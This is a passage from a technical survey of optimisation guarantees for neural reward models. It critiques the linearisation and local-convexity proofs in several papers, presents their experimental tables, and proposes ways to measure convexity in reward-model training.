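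The mistake enters in Supplement F of the paper, which derives the concavity theorem in one sentence from an earlier proposition about how much the gradient of the objective can vary. For a fixed policy, the proof of that proposition shows that the gradients at any two settings of the weights differ by at most order 1/√m. Integrating this difference along the line from θ to θ′ gives an error of order ‖θ′ − θ‖/√m, but the theorem omits the factor ‖θ′ − θ‖.

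Limiting how far the reward weights θ can move from their start would repair the statement, but the algorithm projects only the action-value weights W and leaves θ unconstrained. A later corollary assumes that the reward weights lie in a bounded set, without giving its size. If θ must stay within radius B of its start, the error is of order B/√m. But with the 1/m output scaling, the reward's Lipschitz constant in its weights is 1/√m, so no reward in this ball differs from the starting one by more than B/√m at any input. The theorem therefore allows an error as large, up to a constant, as the difference between the best and worst rewards in the ball.

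The bound has this form because the proof doesn't use the fact that few neurons switch. Its lemma on linearisation error adds the network's Lipschitz constant to that of its linearisation, giving 2/√m. Any two functions with those Lipschitz constants would satisfy the same bound, however curved they were.

The convergence theorem for the reward has the same weakness, because a wide network satisfies its guarantee before any training. Another lemma in the paper bounds the gradient norm by 2/(√m(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. The squared norm is therefore of order 1/m, which for a wide network is below the error of order m^(−1/2) that the theorem allows.

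These small numbers also limit what the reward can express. If an expert picks one action over another three times in four, the gap between their rewards is 1.10. If each action's reward can move by at most B/√m, producing that gap requires B to be about 0.55√m. Each neuron's weight vector then has to move by about 0.55, compared with a starting length of about 1. For d = 10, that is far enough for 92% of the neurons to switch, so the network is no longer close to its linearisation.

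Dividing by √m instead of m changes the Lipschitz constant from 1/√m to 1. Some definitions in the supplement to Zhang and colleagues' paper use the √m scaling, although the main text does not. The table compares the two scalings, ignoring constants and the discount factor.

| Quantity, per state-action pair | Output divided by m | Output divided by √m |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in reward within radius B | B/√m | B |
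| Concavity error from adding Lipschitz constants | B/√m | B |
| Average concavity error from counting switches | B²/m | B²/√m |
| Radius needed to change a reward by 1 | √m | 1 |
| Switch-counting error at that radius | 1 | 1/√m |

With division by √m, the argument in Supplement F gives an error that doesn't shrink with width. Counting switches instead gives a useful theorem, because the reward can change by 1 while the concavity error falls like 1/√m. With B = 1 and d = 10, the error falls to 1% of the largest possible change in the objective at a width of about 250,000. However, the theorem requires a projection or penalty to keep θ in the ball, and it guarantees only the best reward inside the ball. It also requires well-spread inputs. The states in a handful of expert recordings are a fixed, finite set, so the worst-case rate of m^(−1/6) applies, and a million neurons reduce the error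 only tenfold.

The corollary on sample size inherits the problem with scaling. To get within ε of the true parameters' likelihood with probability 1 − δ, it asks for

n ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / (ε² m² (1 − γ)²)

recordings. The version for bounded rewards, given earlier, had the square of the largest reward in the numerator. Here 1/m has taken the place of the largest reward, so wider networks appear to need less data. For ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, the formula asks for 8 recordings at width 10,000 and less than a tenth of a recording at width 100,000.

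The corollary's proof also claims that approximate concavity makes the optimal reward unique. Even exact concavity allows a flat top with many maximisers.

### Robots and one recording

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, giving each method a single expert trajectory. The scores below are total rewards, averaged over three random seeds. Behaviour cloning, described earlier, imitates the expert directly, and f-IRL learns a reward by matching the states the expert visits.

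| Robot | Behaviour cloning | f-IRL | Zhang and colleagues | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 21 | 2,994 | 3,263 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 4,650 | 5,075 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 4,483 | 5,182 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 4,854 | 4,920 | 5,926 |

The method reaches between 83% and more than 99% of the expert's score. IQ-Learn, which learns action values directly, scores higher on Hopper, at 3,546. But Zhang and colleagues found its training unstable and could not reproduce some of its published scores, so they reported those from its original paper.

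These results are good, but the theorem doesn't explain them. The reward network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and at that width up to 31% of the neurons could switch even under the favourable estimate above. The experiments also used continuous actions, the Adam optimiser, and ten episodes of policy training before each reward step. The results support the algorithm's practical value and suggest that neural rewards can be easier to train than the worst cases imply, though the reasons may be unrelated to linearity.

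### When the first layer has to find a direction

Linearisation keeps the features almost fixed at their starting values. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study a case in which the features have to change. Their inputs are Gaussian vectors with d coordinates, and the true reward depends on only one hidden direction v:

r*(x) = s(v·x),

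where s is a polynomial with a finite maximum. The training data are noisy scores of single responses, not comparisons. The reward model is a two-layer network that averages the outputs of N neurons.

Training has two stages. In the first, the outer weights stay fixed and gradient steps rotate the neurons' unit-length weight vectors. Each sample with score y gets a weight of exp(y/β₁), where β₁ is a temperature, so high-scoring samples count for more. In the second, the neurons stay fixed and a weighted ridge regression, which is least squares with a quadratic penalty, fits the outer weights. The second stage is strongly convex because the reward is linear in the outer weights, so all the non-convexity is in the first stage.

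At the start of training, the overlap between a random neuron and v, measured as the inner product of their unit vectors, is typically only about 1/√d, or 0.03 when d = 1,000. How quickly training can increase it depends on the shape of s. For example, s(u) = −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3) has equal peaks at u = ±√3. For Gaussian u, this function has no correlation with any polynomial of degree three or less, so the learning signal near the start is extremely weak. This s has an information exponent of 4, and the number of gradient steps needed to align the neuron noticeably with v grows roughly like d³.

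Exponential weighting strengthens the signal. The weighted score expands as

y · exp(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + …

and the square of s does correlate with u² − 1, a polynomial of degree two. The lowest degree that any transformation of the scores can reach is the generative exponent, here 2. With the weighting, the number of steps needed falls to order β₁²·d, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 1,000 and a fixed β₁, the difference between d³ and d is a factor of a million.

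The temperature must not be too low, or a few misleading high-scoring samples dominate before the neurons have found the direction. Higuchi and colleagues prove that above a fixed threshold, which does not depend on d, a constant fraction of the neurons end up pointing almost exactly along v. A previous analysis needed a temperature that grew with the logarithm of d, which would weaken the signal as the problem got harder. Doubling β₁ also quadruples the number of steps in this example.

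Linearisation would not capture this process. A neuron has to turn through nearly a right angle to line up with v, which for a ReLU neuron would change whether it is on or off for about half of all inputs. The features of a network linearised around random weights favour no direction, so the network has to search the whole space of degree-four polynomials in d variables. With d = 1,000, there are about 42 billion independent terms of exactly degree four. The trained network, by contrast, only has to fit a function of one variable after stage one. Its output is an average over neurons, the same 1/m scaling that prevented Zhang and colleagues' network from being both expressive and nearly linear.

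Stage two connects the fitted reward to a policy at a second temperature, β₂, which serves as β in the KL-regularised objective and can be lower than β₁. A lower β₂ makes the policy favour high rewards more strongly, but it also magnifies errors in the fitted reward. If s has simple rounded peaks, halving β₂ multiplies the part of the error bound due to limited samples by about 2.6, not counting a separate factor for coverage. That part shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so offsetting the increase requires about 45 times as many samples.

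This bound uses the observed scores as weights. Using weights from a previously fitted, imperfect reward is closer to practice but requires many more samples. The exponents then depend on the dimension of the space spanned by v and all the neurons' directions. With ten dimensions, halving β₂ increases the worst-case bound on the number of samples about 16,000-fold. Higuchi and colleagues therefore recommend choosing β₂ as close to the target temperature as possible while keeping the learning error tolerable.

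The theory shows that learning features can be feasible without convexity, but its setting is narrow. The stage-one analysis keeps only the leading part of the gradient near the start, and the bounds on the policy assume a perfect policy step. The weighting also needs a numerical score for each sample. A comparison gives only the sign of a noisy difference, so the result does not carry over directly to Bradley-Terry training.

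### Does fine-tuning stay close to linear?

Reward models for language start from a pretrained network, which has already learned many features. This makes small weight movements more plausible than they are from a random start, but the wide-network proofs rely on random starting weights. According to *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026), earlier work by Sun and Raskutti extends the fixed-kernel result to pretrained starting points, but only for fully connected networks. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) describes the linear approximation as proven for infinitely wide, randomly initialised networks under squared loss, but supported only by experiments for pretrained language models. *LARK* (2026), which selects reasoning traces for training a smaller model, assumes small weight movement as one of the conditions of its proof.

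The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) note that Malladi and colleagues had earlier found kernel-like behaviour in some fine-tuning runs but not in others. Malladi's group stressed the role of meaningful prompts, which make the new task resemble the pretraining task. A reward model usually gets a new output head instead, so its training resembles pretraining less.

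Rahimi Afzal and colleagues propose to enforce linearity by adding a penalty of (λ/2) times the squared distance from the pretrained weights. Under squared loss, with a constant penalty, the weights then stay within a distance of

2 × (Lipschitz constant of the outputs) × (initial error) / λ.

If the network's gradient is Lipschitz with constant L_g, then at distance ρ from the starting parameters the network differs from its first-order expansion by at most L_gρ²/2. Doubling λ therefore cuts this bound to a quarter. The paper's own theorem bounds the difference between two separately trained models, one nonlinear and one linearised, and is much looser. Its bound grows in proportion to training time and stays positive even if the network is exactly linear.

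They measured the gap for RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, on two classification tasks. They trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained matrices fixed and adds to some of them the product of two thin trainable matrices. The table shows the results for different values of λ. The divergence is the KL divergence between the predictions of the fine-tuned and linearised models.

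| Task | λ | Distance from start | Divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| | 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| | 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| | 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| | 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

The penalty brings the fine-tuned and linearised models closer, and a moderate penalty reduces accuracy only slightly, but the models' predictions still differ noticeably. As a reference point, predictions of 90% and 40% for the same label have a divergence of 0.55. On the sentiment task, a penalty of 10 cuts the distance from the starting point by a factor of more than seven but the divergence by only a fifth, and a weak penalty of 0.1 gives a slightly higher divergence than no penalty. The evidence that the penalty makes the fine-tuned model closer to linear is stronger than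 the evidence that the linearised model can replace it.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also computed the tangent kernel on 32 training examples before fine-tuning and found that its smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero. So even where linearisation is accurate, the PL condition may hold only with a tiny constant, which guarantees only very slow convergence.

Low-rank adapters make the reward nonlinear in the trained parameters even when the network is linear in its weight matrix. The adapter parameterises the change in that matrix as a product PQ, so the reward is linear in PQ but not jointly linear in P and Q. The two-weight reward has the same structure, with numbers in place of matrices. Searching over low-rank changes instead doesn't restore convexity, because the average of two rank-one matrices can have rank two. Engineers usually start one factor at zero, so the first-order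 expansion at initialisation doesn't depend on changes to the other factor. Training few parameters therefore doesn't guarantee near-linear training.

Theory also suggests that the size of the required change matters. *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels* (2024) studies a model in which the correct low-rank change can be small or large. In its simulations, a large change can take many more samples to learn, and the problem starts to resemble finding a hidden direction from scratch. Where the transition happens is still an open question. This suggests that linearising a reward model is most plausible when the pretrained features already separate good responses from bad ones, and least plausible when labellers care about something the pretrained model barely represents.

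None of these studies measures linearity in a scalar reward trained on comparisons, and reward training differs from their tasks in important ways, including its new head. If the head starts at zero, the reward's gradient with respect to every weight below it is zero. Linearising at that point gives the old linear reward on frozen features, and full training departs from it as soon as the head grows. A small random head has nearly the same effect. Training the head first and linearising afterwards would avoid the problem, because the gradients for the lower layers would then start at a useful size.

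A network trained with squared loss can fit its targets at a finite distance from its starting weights. But if a network trained with logistic loss can rank every recorded pair correctly, no finite weights are optimal, so without a penalty or early stopping its weights eventually move beyond any fixed distance from the start. A penalty on that distance prevents this as well as simplifying the proof, though a strong one would also shrink the reward gaps.

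Engineers can test linearity directly on a trained reward model. For each pair of responses, they can compare the actual change in the reward gap since the start of training with the change that the first-order expansion predicts at the same weights. This takes one extra derivative calculation per response. The test should include responses from the policy as well as from the comparison data, because a neuron that never switches between active and inactive on the recorded pairs may still do so on text the policy has learned to write.

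## One-point convexity near the true reward: proofs and measurements

A proof based on linearisation requires the weights to stay near their initial values. A local proof instead shows that the loss curves upwards throughout a ball around the true parameters θ*, and requires training to start inside that ball. Gradient descent then converges at a geometric rate, whatever the loss's shape outside the ball.

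### Why the loss curves upwards at the true parameters

For a neural reward, the curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss has two terms, and only one of them can be negative. For a pair of responses with reward gap z, averaging that term over the labellers' verdicts gives

(sigmoid(z) − p) · (curvature of z along v),

where p is the true probability that labellers prefer the first response, and v is the direction in which the weights move. At θ* the model predicts p exactly, so this term vanishes. The other term is never negative, and it is positive wherever z has a slope along v. The expected loss is therefore strongly convex at θ* unless some change in the weights leaves every reward gap the same to first order.

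If the network is smooth, some of this curvature remains near θ*. If the curvature is at least m at θ* and changes by at most H per unit of distance, it is at least m/2 everywhere within m/(2H) of θ*.

For example, when both weights of the two-weight reward equal w, the reward gap is w², and a true gap of 1 puts the target at w = 1. The curvature is 0.79 at the target and changes by at most 1.9 per unit of w, so the recipe gives a radius of 0.21. But the loss is convex for every w above 0.56, and the plain form of one-point convexity holds for every positive w.

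### Cross-entropy with the right number of neurons

Fu, Chi and Liang (2018), in *Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy*, carry out this programme for a small network. Its label is 1 with probability

(1/K) · Σ sigmoid(w_k·x),

where x is an input with d coordinates and w₁ to w_K are the weight vectors of K neurons. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the observed labels, which is also what Bradley-Terry training minimises.

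If K = 1 and x is the feature difference between two responses, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, whose loss is already convex everywhere. With more neurons, it is no longer a Bradley-Terry model with a single reward, but it could describe K equally common kinds of labeller, each with its own linear reward. The theorem does not cover a neural reward, which would put the whole network inside one sigmoid.

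The theorem assumes that the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors and that no true weight vector is longer than 1. Its constants depend on three quantities. κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the true weight matrix, λ is the product of the ratios of every singular value to the smallest, and ρ measures how much the sigmoid's slope varies over the inputs. If the number of samples is at least of order

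d · K⁵ · log²(d) · (κ²λ/ρ)²,

then with probability at least 1 − d⁻¹⁰ the training loss has curvature of at least order ρ/(K²κ²λ) everywhere within distance

r = (c/√K) · ρ/(κ²λ)

of the true weights, where c is an unspecified constant. The result covers the loss on the actual sample, and it holds at every point of the ball at once, so gradient descent can reuse the same data at each step.

The ball is small even in good conditions. If the true weight vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, then κ = λ = 1 and ρ is about 0.0021. The factor (1/ρ)² alone multiplies the required sample size by about 220,000. The guarantee is much weaker when neurons have similar weight vectors. For two weight vectors only 10 degrees apart, κ²λ is about 1,500 and ρ is about 0.0000018, so the guaranteed radius is roughly 1.8 million times smaller than for perpendicular vectors.

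Because the labels are random, the weights that minimize the training loss are not exactly the true weights. Fu and colleagues prove that the ball contains a single stationary point, whose distance from the true weights is of order (K^(9/4)κ²λ/ρ)·√(d log(n)/n) for n samples, and that gradient descent from anywhere in the ball converges to it. In simulations with three neurons and up to 25 input coordinates, runs from 20 random starting points usually converged to the same minimum once the sample was large enough.

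A tensor method from earlier work finds the starting point by correlating the labels with products of input coordinates. For Gaussian inputs, the resulting table of numbers is a sum of simple pieces, one per neuron, and each piece gives the direction of one weight vector. A linear system then gives the lengths and signs. With enough samples, the estimate lands inside the ball, so the whole procedure has a global guarantee. But the decomposition relies on the exact moments of the Gaussian distribution, and the distribution of feature differences between two pieces of text is not known. Without a known distribution, the theorem still describes the loss near the true weights but doesn't provide a way to find a starting point there.

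### Extra neurons join the minima together

Fu and colleagues give the learner exactly as many neurons as the network that produced the labels, while Safran and colleagues study learners with more. Safran and colleagues use the setting of Safran and Shamir's experiments, described earlier, in which the target is a sum of k ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors, here of length 1.

With exactly k neurons, the curvature at every global minimum is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, in every direction. The loss is strongly convex in some neighbourhood of each minimum, but the theorem does not give the neighbourhood's size.

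One extra neuron changes this, because two neurons can now represent a single true vector v with weights αv and (1 − α)v, and every α between 0 and 1 gives the same function. The global minima form connected sets, which rule out strong one-point convexity just as the curve of minimisers did for the two-weight reward. Safran and colleagues prove that strong one-point convexity fails even for moves perpendicular to the current weights, which do not slide along the connected set. The PL condition also fails, and the loss is not convex near any minimum where it is differentiable.

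Their counterexample moves the two neurons apart along a direction u perpendicular to v, to αv + εu and (1 − α)v − εu. The two changes cancel wherever both neurons are on, so the output is wrong only for inputs close to a switching boundary. These inputs are a fraction of order ε of the total, and the error on them is also of order ε. The loss, an average of squared errors, is therefore of order ε³, and the gradient is of order ε². Halving ε divides the loss by about 8 but the squared gradient by about 16, so no constant μ can satisfy the PL condition. The same argument applies to the Bradley-Terry loss if the responses vary continuously, because for small errors its excess over the minimum is also roughly quadratic in the error of the reward gap.

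Directions like this are rare. Take m neurons for each true vector, each starting at v/m, and let every neuron make a small sideways move. Safran and colleagues show that the curvature along the combined move is at least

¼ · (squared length of the sum of all moves) + ¼(1 − 2/π) · (sum over true vectors of the squared length of their neurons' combined move),

minus an error of order ε^2.5. This bound is close to zero only if the moves within each group nearly cancel. For a random direction in high dimension, the separate moves are almost perpendicular, and the bound comes to about 0.34 times the squared distance.

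They also claim that gradient descent with small random perturbations, the same for every neuron, converges to the chosen minimum under a condition of this kind. The claim is false as stated. A loss that depends only on the sum of the weight vectors meets the condition, but every step on it moves all neurons by the same amount. The difference between two neurons never changes, so a run that starts with the wrong difference never reaches the chosen minimum. It may still reach another minimum that is just as good, which would be enough for a reward model.

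Adding neurons removes the one-point convexity that a local proof needs, but it does not make training harder. In their experiments, Safran and Shamir found no bad minima once the learner had two or more extra neurons. Safran and colleagues explain this by showing that if a non-global minimum has weight vectors whose lengths add up to at most k, then at least one of its neurons can be split into two that point the same way, turning the minimum into a saddle from which the loss can decrease. They ran gradient descent 500 times for each size from 6 to 100 neurons, and every minimum it found met the length condition. Extra neurons therefore remove many of the bad minima that make a local proof necessary. A reward model built on a large language model almost certainly has extra neurons, so theorems that assume none are a poor guide to it.

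### Two local analyses of reward learning

Two recent papers apply local arguments to learning from comparisons. In both, the non-convexity comes from something other than the reward itself.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let labellers differ in reliability. A labeller with characteristics x prefers the first response with probability

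sigmoid(σ(x) · θ·z), where σ(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x).

Here z is the feature difference between the responses, θ holds the reward weights, and ψ₀ and ψ are known features of the labeller. A labeller with a large positive σ picks the better response consistently, one with σ near zero picks almost at random, and one with a negative σ tends to pick the worse response. The loss is convex in θ for fixed γ and in γ for fixed θ, but not in both together, because the model multiplies θ and γ. The fixed term ψ₀ sets the scale; without it, doubling θ and halving γ would leave the loss unchanged, as with the two-weight reward.

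The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on θ and a gradient step on γ. Its guarantee needs bounded features and parameters, and enough variety among responses and labellers for each block to have positive curvature when the other is at its true value. The condition on variety requires two matrices, the averages of σ(x)²·zzᵀ and (θ*·z)²·ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ at the true parameters, to have smallest eigenvalues λ_φ and λ_ψ above zero. A further condition limits the coupling between the blocks:

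M < min(λ_φ, λ_ψ) / (6c₀),

where M is the size of the mixed second derivatives of the expected loss at the truth and c₀ is a constant from the proof. An error in γ pushes θ off course by an amount proportional to M, and θ's own curvature pulls it back, so the pull has to win. If all labellers are equally reliable and their features ψ average zero and are independent of the responses, M is exactly zero. Strong differences in reliability can make it large.

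Suppose both starting errors are at most b/√2, with b below some constant b₀, and the step sizes are small enough. After T rounds on n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/n,

‖θ_T − θ*‖² + ‖γ_T − γ*‖² ≤ ρᵀb² + c₁ log(1/δ)/((1 − ρ)n),

where ρ is a contraction factor below 1, and the superscript T is the number of rounds. More rounds shrink the first term, and only more data shrinks the second. Liu and colleagues do not give a value for b₀, and the theorem assumes a start inside the radius. One natural candidate is γ = 0 with θ fitted alone, which is a convex problem. That start is close to the truth if ψ₀ already captures most of the variation in reliability.

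In their simulations, the starting values were random numbers between −1 and 1. Such a start is typically about 1.6 away from the true parameters, farther than the origin, which is 0.89 away. The algorithm converged anyway, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true parameters 94.8% to 95.8% of the time with 200 to 600 comparisons. For this small, five-parameter problem, the actual basin is evidently much wider than a conservative proof would imply.

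Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study an agent that cannot see the true state of its environment, such as a conversational assistant that sees a user's words but not the user's goals. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state, and updates it by Bayes' rule using a learned model of how states change and what observations they produce. The reward step fits a Bradley-Terry model to features computed from these beliefs, so errors in the learned dynamics cause errors in the features.

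The local assumption concerns the dynamics. The learned dynamics parameters must lie within a fixed radius of the true ones, and every model in the allowed set must satisfy

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two hidden states under the same action, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between their observation distributions. Each is 1 when the distributions it compares are identical. The condition requires κ_P to exceed 0.6 when κ_Φ is 0.5, and 0.75 when observations almost reveal the state and κ_Φ is near 0. More informative observations make the condition harder to meet because the proof has to allow for a Bayesian update that magnifies a small disagreement between beliefs.

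Under this condition, the expected belief error is at most 1/(1 − α) times a bound on the error that the wrong model adds in a single step. With κ_Φ = 0.5, that factor is 2 when κ_P is 0.8 and 20 when κ_P is 0.62. The ball can have any positive radius, but κ_P and κ_Φ are worst cases over the allowed models, so a larger ball tends to lower them.

Zolnouri and Cayci estimate the dynamics with a version of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between inferring the hidden states and updating the parameters. They prove that it contracts locally towards the true parameters if the observations contain enough information to identify them, and that with finite data it ends in a neighbourhood whose size depends on the sample. The local contraction again requires starting near the true dynamics. Their bound on the reward error is a sum of three terms, due to the limited number of comparisons,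 errors in the dynamics and regularisation. More comparisons shrink only the first term. They also extend the belief bound to neural dynamics, but only where linearisation holds.

### Smoothing the loss with gradient noise

The results so far require the loss itself to be well behaved near the target. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan show in *An Alternative View* that stochastic gradient descent needs less, because its noise averages out small bumps. Let x be the current weights, η the step size and ω the noise in the gradient estimate. They split each step in two, with an exact gradient step to y = x − η∇f(x), followed by a random displacement to y − ηω. Following the points y from one step to the next gives, on average,

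y_next = y − η∇g(y), where g(y) = E[f(y − ηω)].

So y moves as if by gradient descent on g, which is the loss f averaged over the range of the noise. The theorem requires only g to be strongly one-point convex. Averaging removes local minima narrower than the noise, but wide ones remain.

If L is the smoothness constant of f, c the constant of one-point convexity for g, and r the largest possible noise, the step size must be below c/L², and also below 1/(2L) and 1/(2c). After enough steps, with probability at least one half,

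‖y − x*‖² ≤ 20 · η²r²(1 + ηL)² / (2ηc − η²L²).

This bound can be loose, as the function x²/2 − 0.1·cos(20x) shows. The function is a bowl with a fine ripple, which creates twelve local minima besides the global one at 0, all within distance 2 of it. Uniform noise that shifts each step by up to 0.157 removes the ripple completely, so g is a perfect bowl with c = 1. But L describes the original function, so it is 41, and the smallest radius the bound can give is about 30. A ball of that radius contains all twelve local minima, so for this function the theorem does not prove that training escapes them. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan suggest restarting with smaller steps inside the first ball, which helps if the loss is smoother there.

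They then tested the assumption on image classifiers, training a ResNet with 1.2 million parameters and a DenseNet with 0.8 million on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At the start of each of 300 epochs, they computed the inner product between the downhill direction and the direction to the run's final weights. It was positive throughout, except early in training for the DenseNet on CIFAR-10. It also stayed positive at 100 random points within distance 0.5 of the weights at each epoch. The pattern did not hold for a third architecture, VGG.

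This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the run itself produces the target. For plain gradient descent with a constant step size η from x₀ to x_T, algebra gives

Σ ∇f(x_t)·(x_t − x_T) = (1/(2η)) · (‖x₀ − x_T‖² + Σ‖x_(t+1) − x_t‖²).

The right-hand side is positive for any loss, so the inner product is positive on average even if the loss doesn't resemble a convex function. With random minibatches and changing step sizes, the equation no longer holds exactly, but some of the bias remains. In a million dimensions, the 100 random points will almost certainly miss the bad directions if those directions are as rare as Safran and colleagues found for their network.

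Kleinberg, Li and Yuan recognise the circularity and report a better test. They trained small networks, with about 10,000 parameters each, 50 times with different random seeds after a shared start of 10 passes. The final weights were at least 40 apart. They then took the inner product of the gradient at every pass of every run with the direction to every run's end point. Only 0.1% of the inner products were not positive for the DenseNet, and 2 out of 343,000 for the ResNet. At a point directly between two end points, the gradient can't lead towards both, but training seems to avoid such regions. A positive sign still establishes only plain one-point convexity, which gives no convergence rate, and because the runs shared a start, the test doesn't show what happens between runs that begin in different places.

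### The convexity ratio

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, measure a quantity that convergence proofs use directly. Many proofs bound the sum of ∇F(x_t)·(x_t − x*) over a run and then use convexity to turn it into a bound on the loss. Tran and colleagues therefore divide one by the other:

convexity ratio = Σ ∇F(x_t)·(x_t − x*) / Σ (F(x_t) − F(x*)).

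F is the loss on the full data or on a very large batch, and x* is the final point of a previous training run. A convex loss has a ratio of at least 1. If the ratio is 0.5, the proof still works, but its bound on the average loss doubles. If the ratio is zero or negative, the proof gives no useful bound. The ratio is in effect the γ of quasar-convexity, averaged over one run.

They trained a ResNet-18 on two image data sets and pre-trained two language models, BERT with 110 million parameters and GPT-2 with 124 million. They ran each task with both stochastic gradient descent with momentum (SGDM) and AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They also checked whether the convexity inequality held between each step and the one before it.

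| Task | Convexity ratio | Between consecutive steps |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AdamW: consistent with convexity; SGDM: always above 0.5 | Convex on average |
| BERT | Between 0.1 and 1 for both optimisers | Shifts between convex and non-convex |
| GPT-2 | Negative for both optimisers | Convex on average |
| ImageNet | Similar lack of convexity to GPT-2 | Non-convex |

Convex theory could therefore explain the success of training for BERT, with bounds up to ten times worse, but not for GPT-2. GPT-2's loss looks convex from each step to the next, but its gradients do not lead towards the reference end point, so local convexity along the path is weak evidence of one-point convexity.

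A negative ratio may mean only that the second run was moving toward a different but equivalent set of weights, so it does not prove that the loss is hard to optimise. In the two-weight reward with a true gap of 1, the single point (−0.5, −0.5) has a ratio of −4.2 relative to the minimiser (1, 1) and +1.4 relative to (−1, −1), though both minimisers encode the same reward. Using a run's own end point avoids this problem but brings back the automatic positive bias. Matching the order of the two runs' hidden units before comparing them would remove some of the ambiguity.

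The same paper also measured smoothness and gradient norms. In many runs, the smoothness estimate was between a thousand and a million. With c = 1 and a smoothness constant of 1,000, the contraction proof for strong one-point convexity would require a step size below 0.000002, but the SGDM runs on images used 0.1. The gradient norm hardly fell in the GPT-2 runs, and on ImageNet it rose, even as the loss improved. Guarantees that training reaches a stationary point, like those for neural rewards learned from demonstrations, do not describe runs like these.

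### How to measure a reward model

None of these experiments involved a reward model, but the method can be applied to one with few changes. Engineers would train the reward model once, save the final weights x*, and train it again from the same pretrained network with a new random seed. At regular checkpoints in the second run, they would compute the loss and its gradient, and from these the convexity ratio. Tran and colleagues used batches of 100,000 examples for these calculations in their language runs, and many comparison data sets are small enough to use whole. Because both runs start from the same pretrained weights, their hidden units are more likely to stay in the same order than those of networks trained from scratch.

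When a reward model can rank every recorded pair correctly, its training loss has no finite minimiser to serve as x*, so engineers should include a small weight penalty in F.

Dividing ∇F(x)·(x − x*) by ‖x − x*‖² at each checkpoint tests the strong form. The smallest ratio is the largest c for which the inequality holds at every checkpoint. Besides random points, the test should include points chosen to try to violate the inequality, such as those reached by moving the weights of two similar neurons in opposite directions.

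The Bradley-Terry loss also makes it possible to find the cause of a low ratio. Since the loss is convex in the reward gaps, any shortfall must come from the way the gaps depend on the weights. For comparison i, let z_i be the reward gap at the current weights x and z_i* the gap at x*. Define the linearisation error as

e_i = z_i* − z_i − ∇z_i·(x* − x).

Then, leaving out any penalty,

∇F(x)·(x − x*) ≥ F(x) − F(x*) − average of sigmoid(−z_i)·|e_i|.

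If the errors are small compared with the gap in loss, the ratio at that checkpoint is close to 1 or higher. In the two-weight example, take the point (−0.5, −0.5) and the target (1, 1). The reward gap has to rise by 0.75, but the linear prediction is a fall of 1.5, so e is 2.25. Convexity in the reward gap contributes +0.127 to the inner product and the linearisation error contributes −0.380, which gives the −0.253 found earlier.

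Sorting the comparisons by sigmoid(−z_i)·|e_i| would show whether a low ratio comes from a few unusual pairs or from the whole data set.

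## Guarantees that assume the best network has been found

Wide-network and local analyses are both attempts to show that training finds a good reward function. Statisticians often skip that problem by setting the optimisation error to zero. They assume that training returns the network with the lowest loss in its class, and ask how good that network is.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves such a guarantee for rewards learned from comparisons. It assumes that every prompt has the same finite set of responses and that the true reward depends on d input coordinates. The fitted reward is the network that makes the N recorded comparisons most probable. The paper does not study how to find that network.

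### Width, depth and smoothness

The class contains fully connected ReLU networks of a chosen width and depth. How closely they can approximate the true reward depends on its smoothness s, roughly the number of bounded derivatives the reward has, which need not be a whole number. The theorem also requires prompts to have a continuous distribution, but text is discrete.

To balance approximation error against estimation error, Luo and colleagues keep the width independent of N and let the depth grow almost as fast as √N. Write Δ² for the squared error of the reward, summed over responses and averaged over prompts. Up to logarithms and constants, their bound on Δ² is of order

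N^(−s/(d + 2s)).

With ten inputs and s = 1, halving the bound takes about 4,096 times as many comparisons. With 1,000 inputs, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰². The best possible rate for ordinary regression on equally smooth functions has twice the exponent in this bound, so a sharper proof might reduce the factor for ten inputs from 4,096 to 64.

The constants are also very large. For ten inputs, s = 1 and 16,384 comparisons, the theorem's formulas give a network 45,600 units wide and about 43,000 layers deep, with about 90 trillion weights. Even with every problem-dependent constant set to 1, the leading term of the bound drops below 1 only after more than 10⁹⁴ comparisons. The result shows that deep reward models can learn any sufficiently smooth reward in the limit, but it gives no useful error bound for a real data set.

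### Where boundedness still matters

The proof never uses convexity in the network's weights, but it does use convexity in the reward gaps. If m is the smallest curvature of the logistic loss over the permitted gaps, then

excess expected loss ≥ ½ · m · λ · Δ²,

where λ measures how well the comparisons connect the responses. (The published proof drops the factor of ½.) A small excess loss therefore forces the reward values to be accurate.

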